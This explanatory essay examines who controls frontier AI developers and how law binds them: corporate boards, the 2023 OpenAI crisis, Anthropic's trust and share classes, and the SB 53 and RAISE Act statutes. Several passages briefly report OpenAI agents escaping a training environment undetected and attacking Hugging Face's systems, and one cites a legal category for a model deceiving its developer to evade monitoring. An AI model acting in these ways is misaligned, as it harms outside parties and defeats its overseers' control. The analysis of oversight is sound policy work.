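# Binding frontier AI developers by law, regulation, shareholder rights and contract

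## Who controls a frontier AI developer today

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, part of Google's parent company Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has belonged to the rocket maker SpaceX since February 2026. OpenAI relies on a nonprofit foundation, and Anthropic on a trust, to keep profit from overriding safety. Both bodies are part of the corporate structure they are meant to restrain. How far they can restrain it depends on who, under ordinary company law, can choose the directors, dismiss them, and go to court if they neglect their duties.

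### Shareholders, directors and the charter

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors. The directors, meeting as a board, make the major decisions and hire and dismiss the executives, who run the business day to day. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, sets the company's purpose, share classes and voting rules, and the votes needed to amend it. (The "OpenAI Charter" is a separate statement of principles.) Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the company and the people it exists to serve.

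Shareholders control an ordinary company. American law expects directors to favour shareholders' returns when safety and profit conflict, especially in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated (McDonnell and Rozenshtein 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*). Legal doctrine gives managers a good deal of leeway, so a board may choose caution, but nothing obliges it to.

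A company's charter can create share classes with different voting rights, so votes need not be proportional to money invested. Founders often use these classes to sell much of a company while keeping control of it. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A special share carries particular voting or veto rights, often with no economic value, and a whole class may consist of one such share. Venture capital funds that invest in young companies buy preferred shares, which usually bring board seats and higher priority for payment. Funds that control the board can then hire and fire senior management (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

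A nonprofit has no shareholders and must put any surplus back into its mission. Its board members typically choose their own successors. A nonprofit can still keep final control of a for-profit company that raises money from investors.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider this form weak on its own, because a company can treat the public benefit as a pretext and the form's built-in duties would hardly slow it down. A company can also abandon the form. xAI was a Nevada public benefit corporation for about a year before becoming an ordinary corporation, according to the conference slides *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026).

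### Who appoints and removes the directors

OpenAI has been a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation since its restructuring in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, but does not describe the power to remove them as "sole". According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a coalition of critics, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote.

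Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus in putting that majority at four of seven seats. At SpaceX, Musk is chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (AFP, 2026) put his share of the votes at more than 82%.

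| Developer | Who appoints directors | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation alone | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders' votes; shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four; a general vote, in which the founders' single share carries 50.1%, elects three | The trust for its four seats; the general vote for the others |
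| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Alphabet's shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin held just over half the votes in 2025 | The same majority |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg held about three-fifths of the votes in 2025 | The same majority |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Shareholders; Musk held over 82% of the votes at the June 2026 listing | Shareholders; Musk's votes would carry even a four-fifths majority |

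Only OpenAI and Anthropic, then, have an internal body whose power over the board does not come from the founders' ordinary votes. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the founders' votes strongly protect against an investor challenge, meaning an attempt by shareholders or funders to escape or remove a constraint. But because of those votes, nobody inside the company could stop the founders.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School writes in an essay for the website ProMarket that Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its most advanced work. Such a board would have no say in choosing Alphabet's directors.

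Even at OpenAI and Anthropic, the separation is weaker than the table suggests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven board members also sat on the company's board in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

### OpenAI in November 2023

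One of these bodies has already tried to use its strongest power. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which controlled the for-profit business directly, had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the days after the crisis, explained that under the bylaws a majority of directors could add or remove members, and that the board answered only to itself. The four directors other than Altman and Brockman formed a majority.

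Fan and Nguyen reconstruct what followed almost day by day. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and the only member of management who had known in advance, became interim chief executive. By Saturday the press was reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted both men back. On Sunday Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive, and she returned to her old post.

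Microsoft and OpenAI's employees decided the matter on Monday. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab inside Microsoft. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the pair and then resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured the employees that it had positions for all of them. Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief three days earlier, also signed.

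By Wednesday 22 November Altman and Brockman had their jobs back. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor as chairman, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only member who stayed on from the old board. Altman did not get a seat at first but regained one later. Microsoft got a non-voting seat, which it has since given up.

The board had acted within its powers, since the bylaws required a majority and the directors had one. Nobody had to persuade a court otherwise, because company law allowed employees to resign and Microsoft to hire them, and that put pressure on the directors. The old directors could lawfully have refused to leave, since only a majority of the board could change its membership. But they could not make 670 people come to work, and if they had stayed, they might have kept full legal control of a company with almost no employees.

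This was a leadership challenge, in which executives try to escape or remove a constraint, usually with support from staff or partners. Microsoft's job offer mattered a good deal because it allowed the signatories to leave together and carry on elsewhere, when they would otherwise have been threatening to make themselves unemployed.

Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School, who wrote a paper on such "mission guardians" with Idan Reiter, takes a harsher view. In an interview with Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, he argued that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while the directors who cared about safety and leading safety-minded researchers left. He describes the outcome correctly, but a single episode cannot show that it was inevitable. The board told its staff little beyond one sentence about candour,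 and former directors have since testified in court that Altman misled them. If the board had presented that evidence on the first day, it might have kept more of its employees.

### Why a single internal body is a weak point

The general argument against relying on such a body has three premises. The first is that a guardian inside a company sees mostly what the company shows it. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described how OpenAI handled safety warnings at the time. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities, for example in biology or hacking. It reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a case to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed that group after consulting the board, and its members had no protection against removal. The board therefore depended on people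 the chief executive had picked when it needed evidence to weigh against the chief executive's view. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments, that members be protected from dismissal, and that OpenAI set aside funding for the work, independent of the company's growth. OpenAI has since dissolved the Preparedness Team, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

Money and staff raise the same difficulty. The OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth some $130 billion at the restructuring, and a right to more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed where the public might want caution. The Foundation's position on staff is firmer. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must provide it with the employees, research and models it reasonably needs,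 free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree about what is reasonable. But those employees still work for the company and will presumably want to keep their jobs.

Second, a body's members can be replaced, or the company can fill it with people unlikely to object. The 2023 board lost all but one of its members within a week. Appointments change a board more slowly. Fried says that Altman selected the current board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company while it considered a stock market listing in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined only the Foundation's board. A director on both boards owes loyalty to the mission when acting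 for the Foundation and must weigh shareholders' returns when acting for the company. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but if those who sit on both boards end up loyal mainly to the company, they would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves.

Giving members permanent seats does not solve this problem, as Fried and Reiter show with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors declined to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. They could not easily be removed and kept their seats, but Unilever bypassed their decision by giving the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

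The third premise is about enforcement. If the body neglects its task, hardly any outsider has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Typically only state attorneys general can enforce nonprofit directors' duties, and Tallarita thinks they are too busy and short of staff to do so. In a public benefit corporation without a nonprofit parent, shareholders hold the right to sue, but the mission may reduce their returns. A founder or donor cannot solve the problem with a tighter contract because, as Tallarita points out, no contract can specify which chief executive to hire, when to dismiss her, or how to balance safety against business in a situation nobody foresaw.

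None of these weaknesses alone would make the board fail. A poorly informed board may still be honest, and directors whom nobody can sue may do their job out of conviction. But a determined chief executive or a large funder can exploit all of these weaknesses at once, and if the board yields, nothing else takes over its role.

### What insiders do better

Defenders of internal bodies can answer that insiders see risks sooner and act faster than any outsider. The people who train a model are usually the first to learn what it can do. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect the gap in expertise between regulators and industry to be even wider in AI than in other industries. They add that companies may move research abroad and that governments in an arms race may not want to restrain developers. An internal committee can avoid many of these problems. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can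 halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. In 2023 OpenAI's board removed the company's chief executive in one day, without a hearing or an appeal.

Nonprofit foundations also control many businesses in Denmark. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these businesses generally match ordinary companies financially, often with less risk and more stability. Evidence on their social conduct is scarcer but points the same way. It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier AI developers, which must keep raising enormous sums while racing one another.

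Acting quickly helps only if somebody notices the danger. In an incident that became public in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. *OpenAI Report Card* describes the escape as undetected, so being close to the model did not help OpenAI in this case.

The reply is still strong enough to justify keeping an internal body, but not to justify relying on one alone. Caputo wants both better internal bodies and public regulation, as do McDonnell and Rozenshtein. McDonnell and Rozenshtein particularly fear that an impressive structure will lead regulators to do less. They also point out that one company's restraint achieves little while its competitors continue at full speed.

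The alternatives differ in who enforces them. Fan and Nguyen stay closest to the present arrangement, proposing that corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Legislators can go further and put duties on developers directly, or give a regulator the power to inspect them and to issue stop orders, which legally require a developer to halt the training, use or release of a model. They can also license independent verifiers, outside organisations that check a developer's safety practices and report on them. Attorneys general can negotiate agreements that they can later enforce in court. Shareholders can hold votes, vetoes and rights to sue, and a government could hold a special share or appoint one or two directors. Suppliers, customers and investors can write safety conditions into their contracts. Liability law can make a developer or its executives pay for the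 harm they cause, with compulsory insurance to ensure that the money is available.

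## What makes a constraint binding, tested on Anthropic's trust

A constraint is binding if it still holds when the people who run a company, or fund it, want to be rid of it. A company that keeps a rule it agrees with has shown very little. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 and lost to him within a week, so the wording of a power cannot settle the matter. Six questions come closer:

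1. Who can change the rule? If the board can amend it by an ordinary vote, it does not bind the board.
2. Who can waive it? A waiver excuses one breach and leaves the rule standing, so it attracts less attention than a repeal.
3. Who has standing to enforce it? Many people may suffer from a breach without any right to bring it to court.
4. How does that enforcer learn of a breach? The evidence usually sits inside the company.
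5. What remedy arrives, and how fast? Damages awarded three years later do not recall a model.
6. Who appoints and pays the enforcer, and who can remove them?

Good answers to five of these questions do not make up for a bad answer to the remaining one. A regulator that can impose enormous fines achieves nothing if it never learns of a breach, or if the company can get the regulator's head dismissed.

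### What only looks like a binding rule

By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic promises in its prospectus to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to slow its development only if the whole industry does. The company may well intend to keep these promises, but a later board could change its mind unless Anthropic has also made them in a contract with somebody who can sue.

Disclosure means telling outsiders what the company has done. In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) promised to publish a yearly account of its progress, measured against its own definition of success. Such an account can help an enforcer with the fourth question, but it does not oblige Anthropic to act on a poor result.

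A power that nobody has to use is easy to mistake for a rule, because the power is real and often large. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but does not have to. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release under OpenAI's safety framework, the company's published document on assessing and limiting severe risks. A binding version would require the committee to halt the release once a model crossed a stated threshold, and would let a named outsider go to court if it did not.

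### The two challenges

Every instrument has to withstand both a leadership challenge from executives and an investor challenge from shareholders or funders. Both groups have roughly the same options but carry them out differently.

| Move | Leadership challenge | Investor challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Replace people | Staff threaten to leave until the directors resign | Shareholders vote directors out, or funders demand seats |
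| Amend | Executives propose a change to the charter and collect votes for it | Large shareholders vote the change through |
| Restructure | Executives move staff and models to another company | Owners sell or split the business and leave the constraint behind in a shell |
| Relocate | The company trains or releases its models in another country | Shareholders reincorporate the company under friendlier law |
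| Delay | Executives withhold information, or litigate until the model is out | Investors bring lawsuits that tie up the enforcer |
| Lobby | Executives ask legislators to weaken or displace the rule | Investors pay for the same campaign |
| Pay the penalty | The company treats the fine as a cost of business | Investors supply the money for it |

Leaders have better information and the staff's loyalty, while investors have the money and, in an ordinary company, the votes. A measure designed to constrain one group can therefore fail to constrain the other, or can even strengthen it. Founders' extra votes, for example, limit investors' control but give leaders more power.

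### Penalties and orders

Whether paying the penalty is worthwhile is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that somebody enforces the rule, *F* the penalty, and *G* what the company gains from the breach. The penalty deters only if

*p* × *F* > *G*

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month. Suppose a developer of that size could release a model a month earlier by skipping a safety test, and that this would raise that month's revenue by 5%, or $280 million. Ignoring costs, if the chance of enforcement is one in five, any penalty below $1.4 billion leaves the company better off on average for breaking the rule. Doubling the chance of enforcement would halve the penalty needed, so better inspection may deter more breaches than higher fines.

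Whether a fine deters the executives depends on what they believe about *p* and *G*. If they think the first company to build a much stronger model will dominate the market, they will put *G* so high that no fine scaled to today's revenue can match it. They may also expect to leave before the company pays. And no company can pay more than it is worth, which limits *F* for the most serious disasters.

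A developer facing a fine can still choose to release the model and pay, but an order to stop removes that choice. If the developer releases the model anyway, a court can raise daily fines until they exceed any conceivable gain and can jail executives for contempt, so nobody has to estimate *G* in advance. Suppliers and banks willing to serve a company that has been fined may also refuse to help it defy a judge.

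But the order has to come in time. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, no court can recall the copies. Whoever seeks the order must also show the danger before the harm happens, when evidence is thinnest, and a mistaken halt can be very expensive. For small breaches that a company can put right afterwards, making it pay is probably better than ordering it to stop.

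### Anthropic's trust as its designers built it

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a good case for testing the six questions because the lawyers who drafted it explained their choices. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Morley, Berger and Simmerman wrote as the company's outside counsel, describes the 2023 design.

Anthropic designed its trust to address a gap in company law, which lets only stockholders elect, remove and sue directors. The general public would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model but has no contract with the company and no vote in it. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allowed its directors to consider the public but did not make them answer to it. Anthropic therefore created what it called a different kind of stockholder. In 2023, as it closed a funding round, it amended its charter to create Class T stock and gave all of it to a trust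 with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The stock let the trust elect one of five directors at first, and that number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed and Anthropic raised more money.

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries. That purpose is the same as the company's, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue a negligent trustee. In this one, according to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic can sue, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The public has no standing, so the parties that could take a trustee to court are the ones the trust is supposed to restrain.

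The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or where the effort would be clearly unreasonable and far exceed the benefit. It must also warn the trustees before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. An ordinary product launch does not obviously count as either.

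Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, for one-year terms, after consulting the company.

The most disputed part of the trust's design was how it could be changed. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained a board majority, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow as the trust gained power. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and argued that an experiment rarely comes out right the first time. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses a language model to check its entries, gives one version of the threshold as 85% of the voting power from November 2025, with an alternative route tied to the founders' own stock.

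AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded from the failsafe that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. That was a fair criticism of the 2023 design, though an 85% threshold is hard to reach if ownership is spread widely. How easily stockholders could reach it depended on who held the stock, and the listing changed who did.

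### What the listing changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. It closed the offering the next day, after selling 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes | No set end |
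| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No | When fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No | No expiry date |
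| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No | A holder who joins a competitor loses it |

Classes F and T are both special shares, with separate powers. The trust's share does not count in the general vote, which decides nearly all shareholder matters except the trust's own board seats. Before the listing, investors with preferred stock had their own director, as loops sets out. The founders now control that seat too, through the general vote.

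Selling shares does not weaken the founders' position. Lichtenberg calculates that each could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, may still control some of those votes. Two charities have signed irrevocable proxies that let him vote their shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

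The founders keep control only if most of them agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes are split in the same proportion as those of Class A holders, so a serious quarrel among the founders would leave the decision to public shareholders.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once the Class F share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. Only one group will be up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would need more than one annual meeting to replace most of the board. Such a buyer could not win a majority while the trust still fills four seats, so the staggered terms matter most if the trust's share is gone too.

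### Who can overrule the trust now

Outside investors very probably cannot do it on their own. They hold less than half of the general vote however many Class A shares they buy, and Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock by Zinner's figures, but their shares have no votes. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the prospectus, the founders can do it if the employees join them, though the summary doesn't give the majority each group would need. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the Class E stock's votes as covering specified protections, which presumably include the trust's own rights.

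At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and his staff defeated the board by threatening to leave together. At Anthropic, the same coalition could overrule the trust by a vote, without threatening to leave. The vote also lets employees side with the trustees against the founders, which OpenAI's staff could do only by declining to leave. But it makes the staff's opinion decisive in disputes where they are likely to trust the executives they work for.

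The charter in force just before the listing gave stockholders no way to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into common stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must lie in the trust agreement, which was then secret. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, still called the trust opaque four days before the prospectus appeared. Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to the prospectus, so that complaint is now largely out of date. Anthropic has also prepared for a future without Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit in that case.

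The public record is incomplete. The earlier charter mentions a voting agreement involving the trust, and loops worried that it might commit the trustees to choosing directors in a certain way. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but nothing called a voting agreement. Anthropic has blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, so outsiders cannot tell how much a delayed release would cost. Morley and colleagues also do not describe any duty on the trustees to tell the public when Anthropic refuses their requests for information.

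### The trust under pressure

If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous, the trustees could not forbid it. As Popular AI points out, the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so Bilanz overstates the trust's power when it says the trust can stop company decisions. It is also unclear whether the board would decide. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires such questions to go to the directors.

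The trustees' remedy is to replace directors, which they could do without a court's permission. A new majority could then stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees would first need to know about the danger, agree among themselves and have candidates willing to take the seats. A director whom the trust had elected resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. In those months the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats, so the trust lacked the majority it had on paper, and a tied vote went to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats now requires an additional approval. If that approval lies with the founders or the company, the trust alone can be sure of only three of the seven seats.

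The trust does better on the sixth question, at least formally. Neither the founders nor the investors appoint trustees, and serving trustees fill vacancies by majority vote. But they must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls a majority of the board, so the trust's own power has helped a founder sit on the committee that receives notice of trustee appointments.

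Turnover has been high. Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, in January, but he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg later listed. Shah runs a global health organisation, and the other three were the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Their distinguished careers outside the trust should make them hard to intimidate, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, as the founding trustee Paul Christiano was. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Trustees like these would need expert help to contradict Anthropic's researchers about a model, and under the 2023 agreement they ask Anthropic for their resources.

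The structure is much stronger against investors. An activist fund could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose every general vote on which the founders agreed. Anthropic's need for money could still give investors influence, since about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from the end of September 2026, but according to Zinner the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Investors would do better to work through employees who own stock. These employees lose money when the share price falls, and they would also hold votes that could help overrule the trust if its caution had caused the fall.

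### The case for the design and the case against it

Defenders see insulation from investors as the main achievement. Directors of most listed companies have to fear that shareholders will replace them if they give up profit for safety, but Anthropic's directors have very little reason to. In the prospectus, the company describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Some evidence also suggests that investors do not suffer when founders keep control. Figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites, show that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on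 special shares.

Morley and colleagues defend the stockholders' override on grounds of flexibility, because trustees can make mistakes, and trustees whom nobody could overrule might wreck the company or drift away from its purpose. Frazier considers the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but says that it rests on "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Stokel-Walker points out that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties.

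Critics argue that the wrong people hold the override. If the danger is a rogue trustee, the power to correct the trust could lie with a court or a public authority. Anthropic has apparently given it to the founders and employees, who have their own reasons to want a model released. The trustees' duty is also vague. They must see that Anthropic "responsibly balances" profit, the interests of people it affects and its public purpose, and a judge could accept almost any decision as some kind of balance. Large shareholders may be able to sue over that balance, but they have the most to lose from caution.

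The structure should impress anyone who thinks impatient shareholders are the main threat to safety at Anthropic. These objections matter more to those who worry about its seven founders racing their competitors, because the listing increased the founders' power and the trust can restrain them only while the employees allow it.

To bind the founders, the trust would need a defined trigger, such as a failed safety test, that obliges the trustees to act. It would also need technical staff whom Anthropic does not pay, a rule that nobody can overrule the trust without an outside party's consent, and somebody with standing to sue trustees who fail to act. Anthropic could write most of these requirements into its charter and the trust agreement now. But the founders and employees who can already overrule the trust could probably vote to remove them, unless a law or an agreement with a public authority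 prevented this.

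## Statutory duties on developers in California and New York

A statutory duty is an obligation that a legislature places on everyone who fits a description, such as anyone who trains a very large AI model. It applies from the day the law takes effect, whether or not any official has examined the company. Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to overrule the company's trust, but neither they nor its board can repeal a statute. A regulator's discretionary power is weaker than a statutory duty in one respect, because the regulator may choose not to use it. If an agency only has the power to forbid releases, a developer can legally release a dangerous model unless the agency has forbidden it.

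The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first state law on frontier developers. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer fails to do so, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, may sue but does not have to, so a statutory duty can lose its effect in practice even if the law is never amended.

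### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner, so xAI cannot stay below the threshold by excluding SpaceX's revenue. All frontier developers must report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but only large ones must publish a framework, and only they face the act's civil penalties.

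The act limits catastrophic risk to cases where a model is foreseeably likely to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Investors' losses from a falling share price do not count as property damage.

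A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of models it uses only internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

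Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A company need not publish a report on a model it keeps for its own research. However, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

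Incidents have separate deadlines. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition covers four events:

- somebody steals or tampers with model weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
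- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

This list leaves out a lot. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed under a billion dollars, only the last item could cover that attack, and OpenAI could argue that it doesn't apply because the agents broke out of their test environment without deceiving anyone. A duty to report every loss of control outside the developer's own systems would apply whether or not the agents deceived anyone.

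SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. A "covered employee" is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a safety tester qualifies and an engineer who trains models may not. Other staff rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. The act does not list journalists among the permitted recipients of these reports.

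Employees who suffer retaliation are the only private parties who can sue under the act. They must show that their report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

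Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in them. This gives boards at least one other source of information if they otherwise depend on the chief executive's appointees, as OpenAI's board did.

The attorney general can seek penalties from large developers of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Penalties apply to missing or defective documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own framework. The act does not provide for stop orders or inspections, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

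### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's. It defined large developers by the same $500 million revenue test instead of by computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also cut both maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier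 drafts.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires much the same framework and transparency reports as SB 53, but a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it gains little by delaying its own conclusion about what happened. The Act defines an incident the same way California does, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might still go unreported.

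New York's bigger difference from California is that it creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can write rules to carry out the act and can consider further reporting and publication requirements. Reports on internal use are due every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. In California, a developer can set another schedule on its own. The department charges large developers proportionate shares of the office's costs, so they cannot cut its funding by withholding contributions. The attorney general sues for the main penalties, and the act bars private lawsuits over violations.

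A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, listing its names, addresses, contacts and major owners. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act gives no safety grounds on which the office could reject a statement. The office can charge a developer $1,000 a day for operating without a statement, plus any fees it owes.

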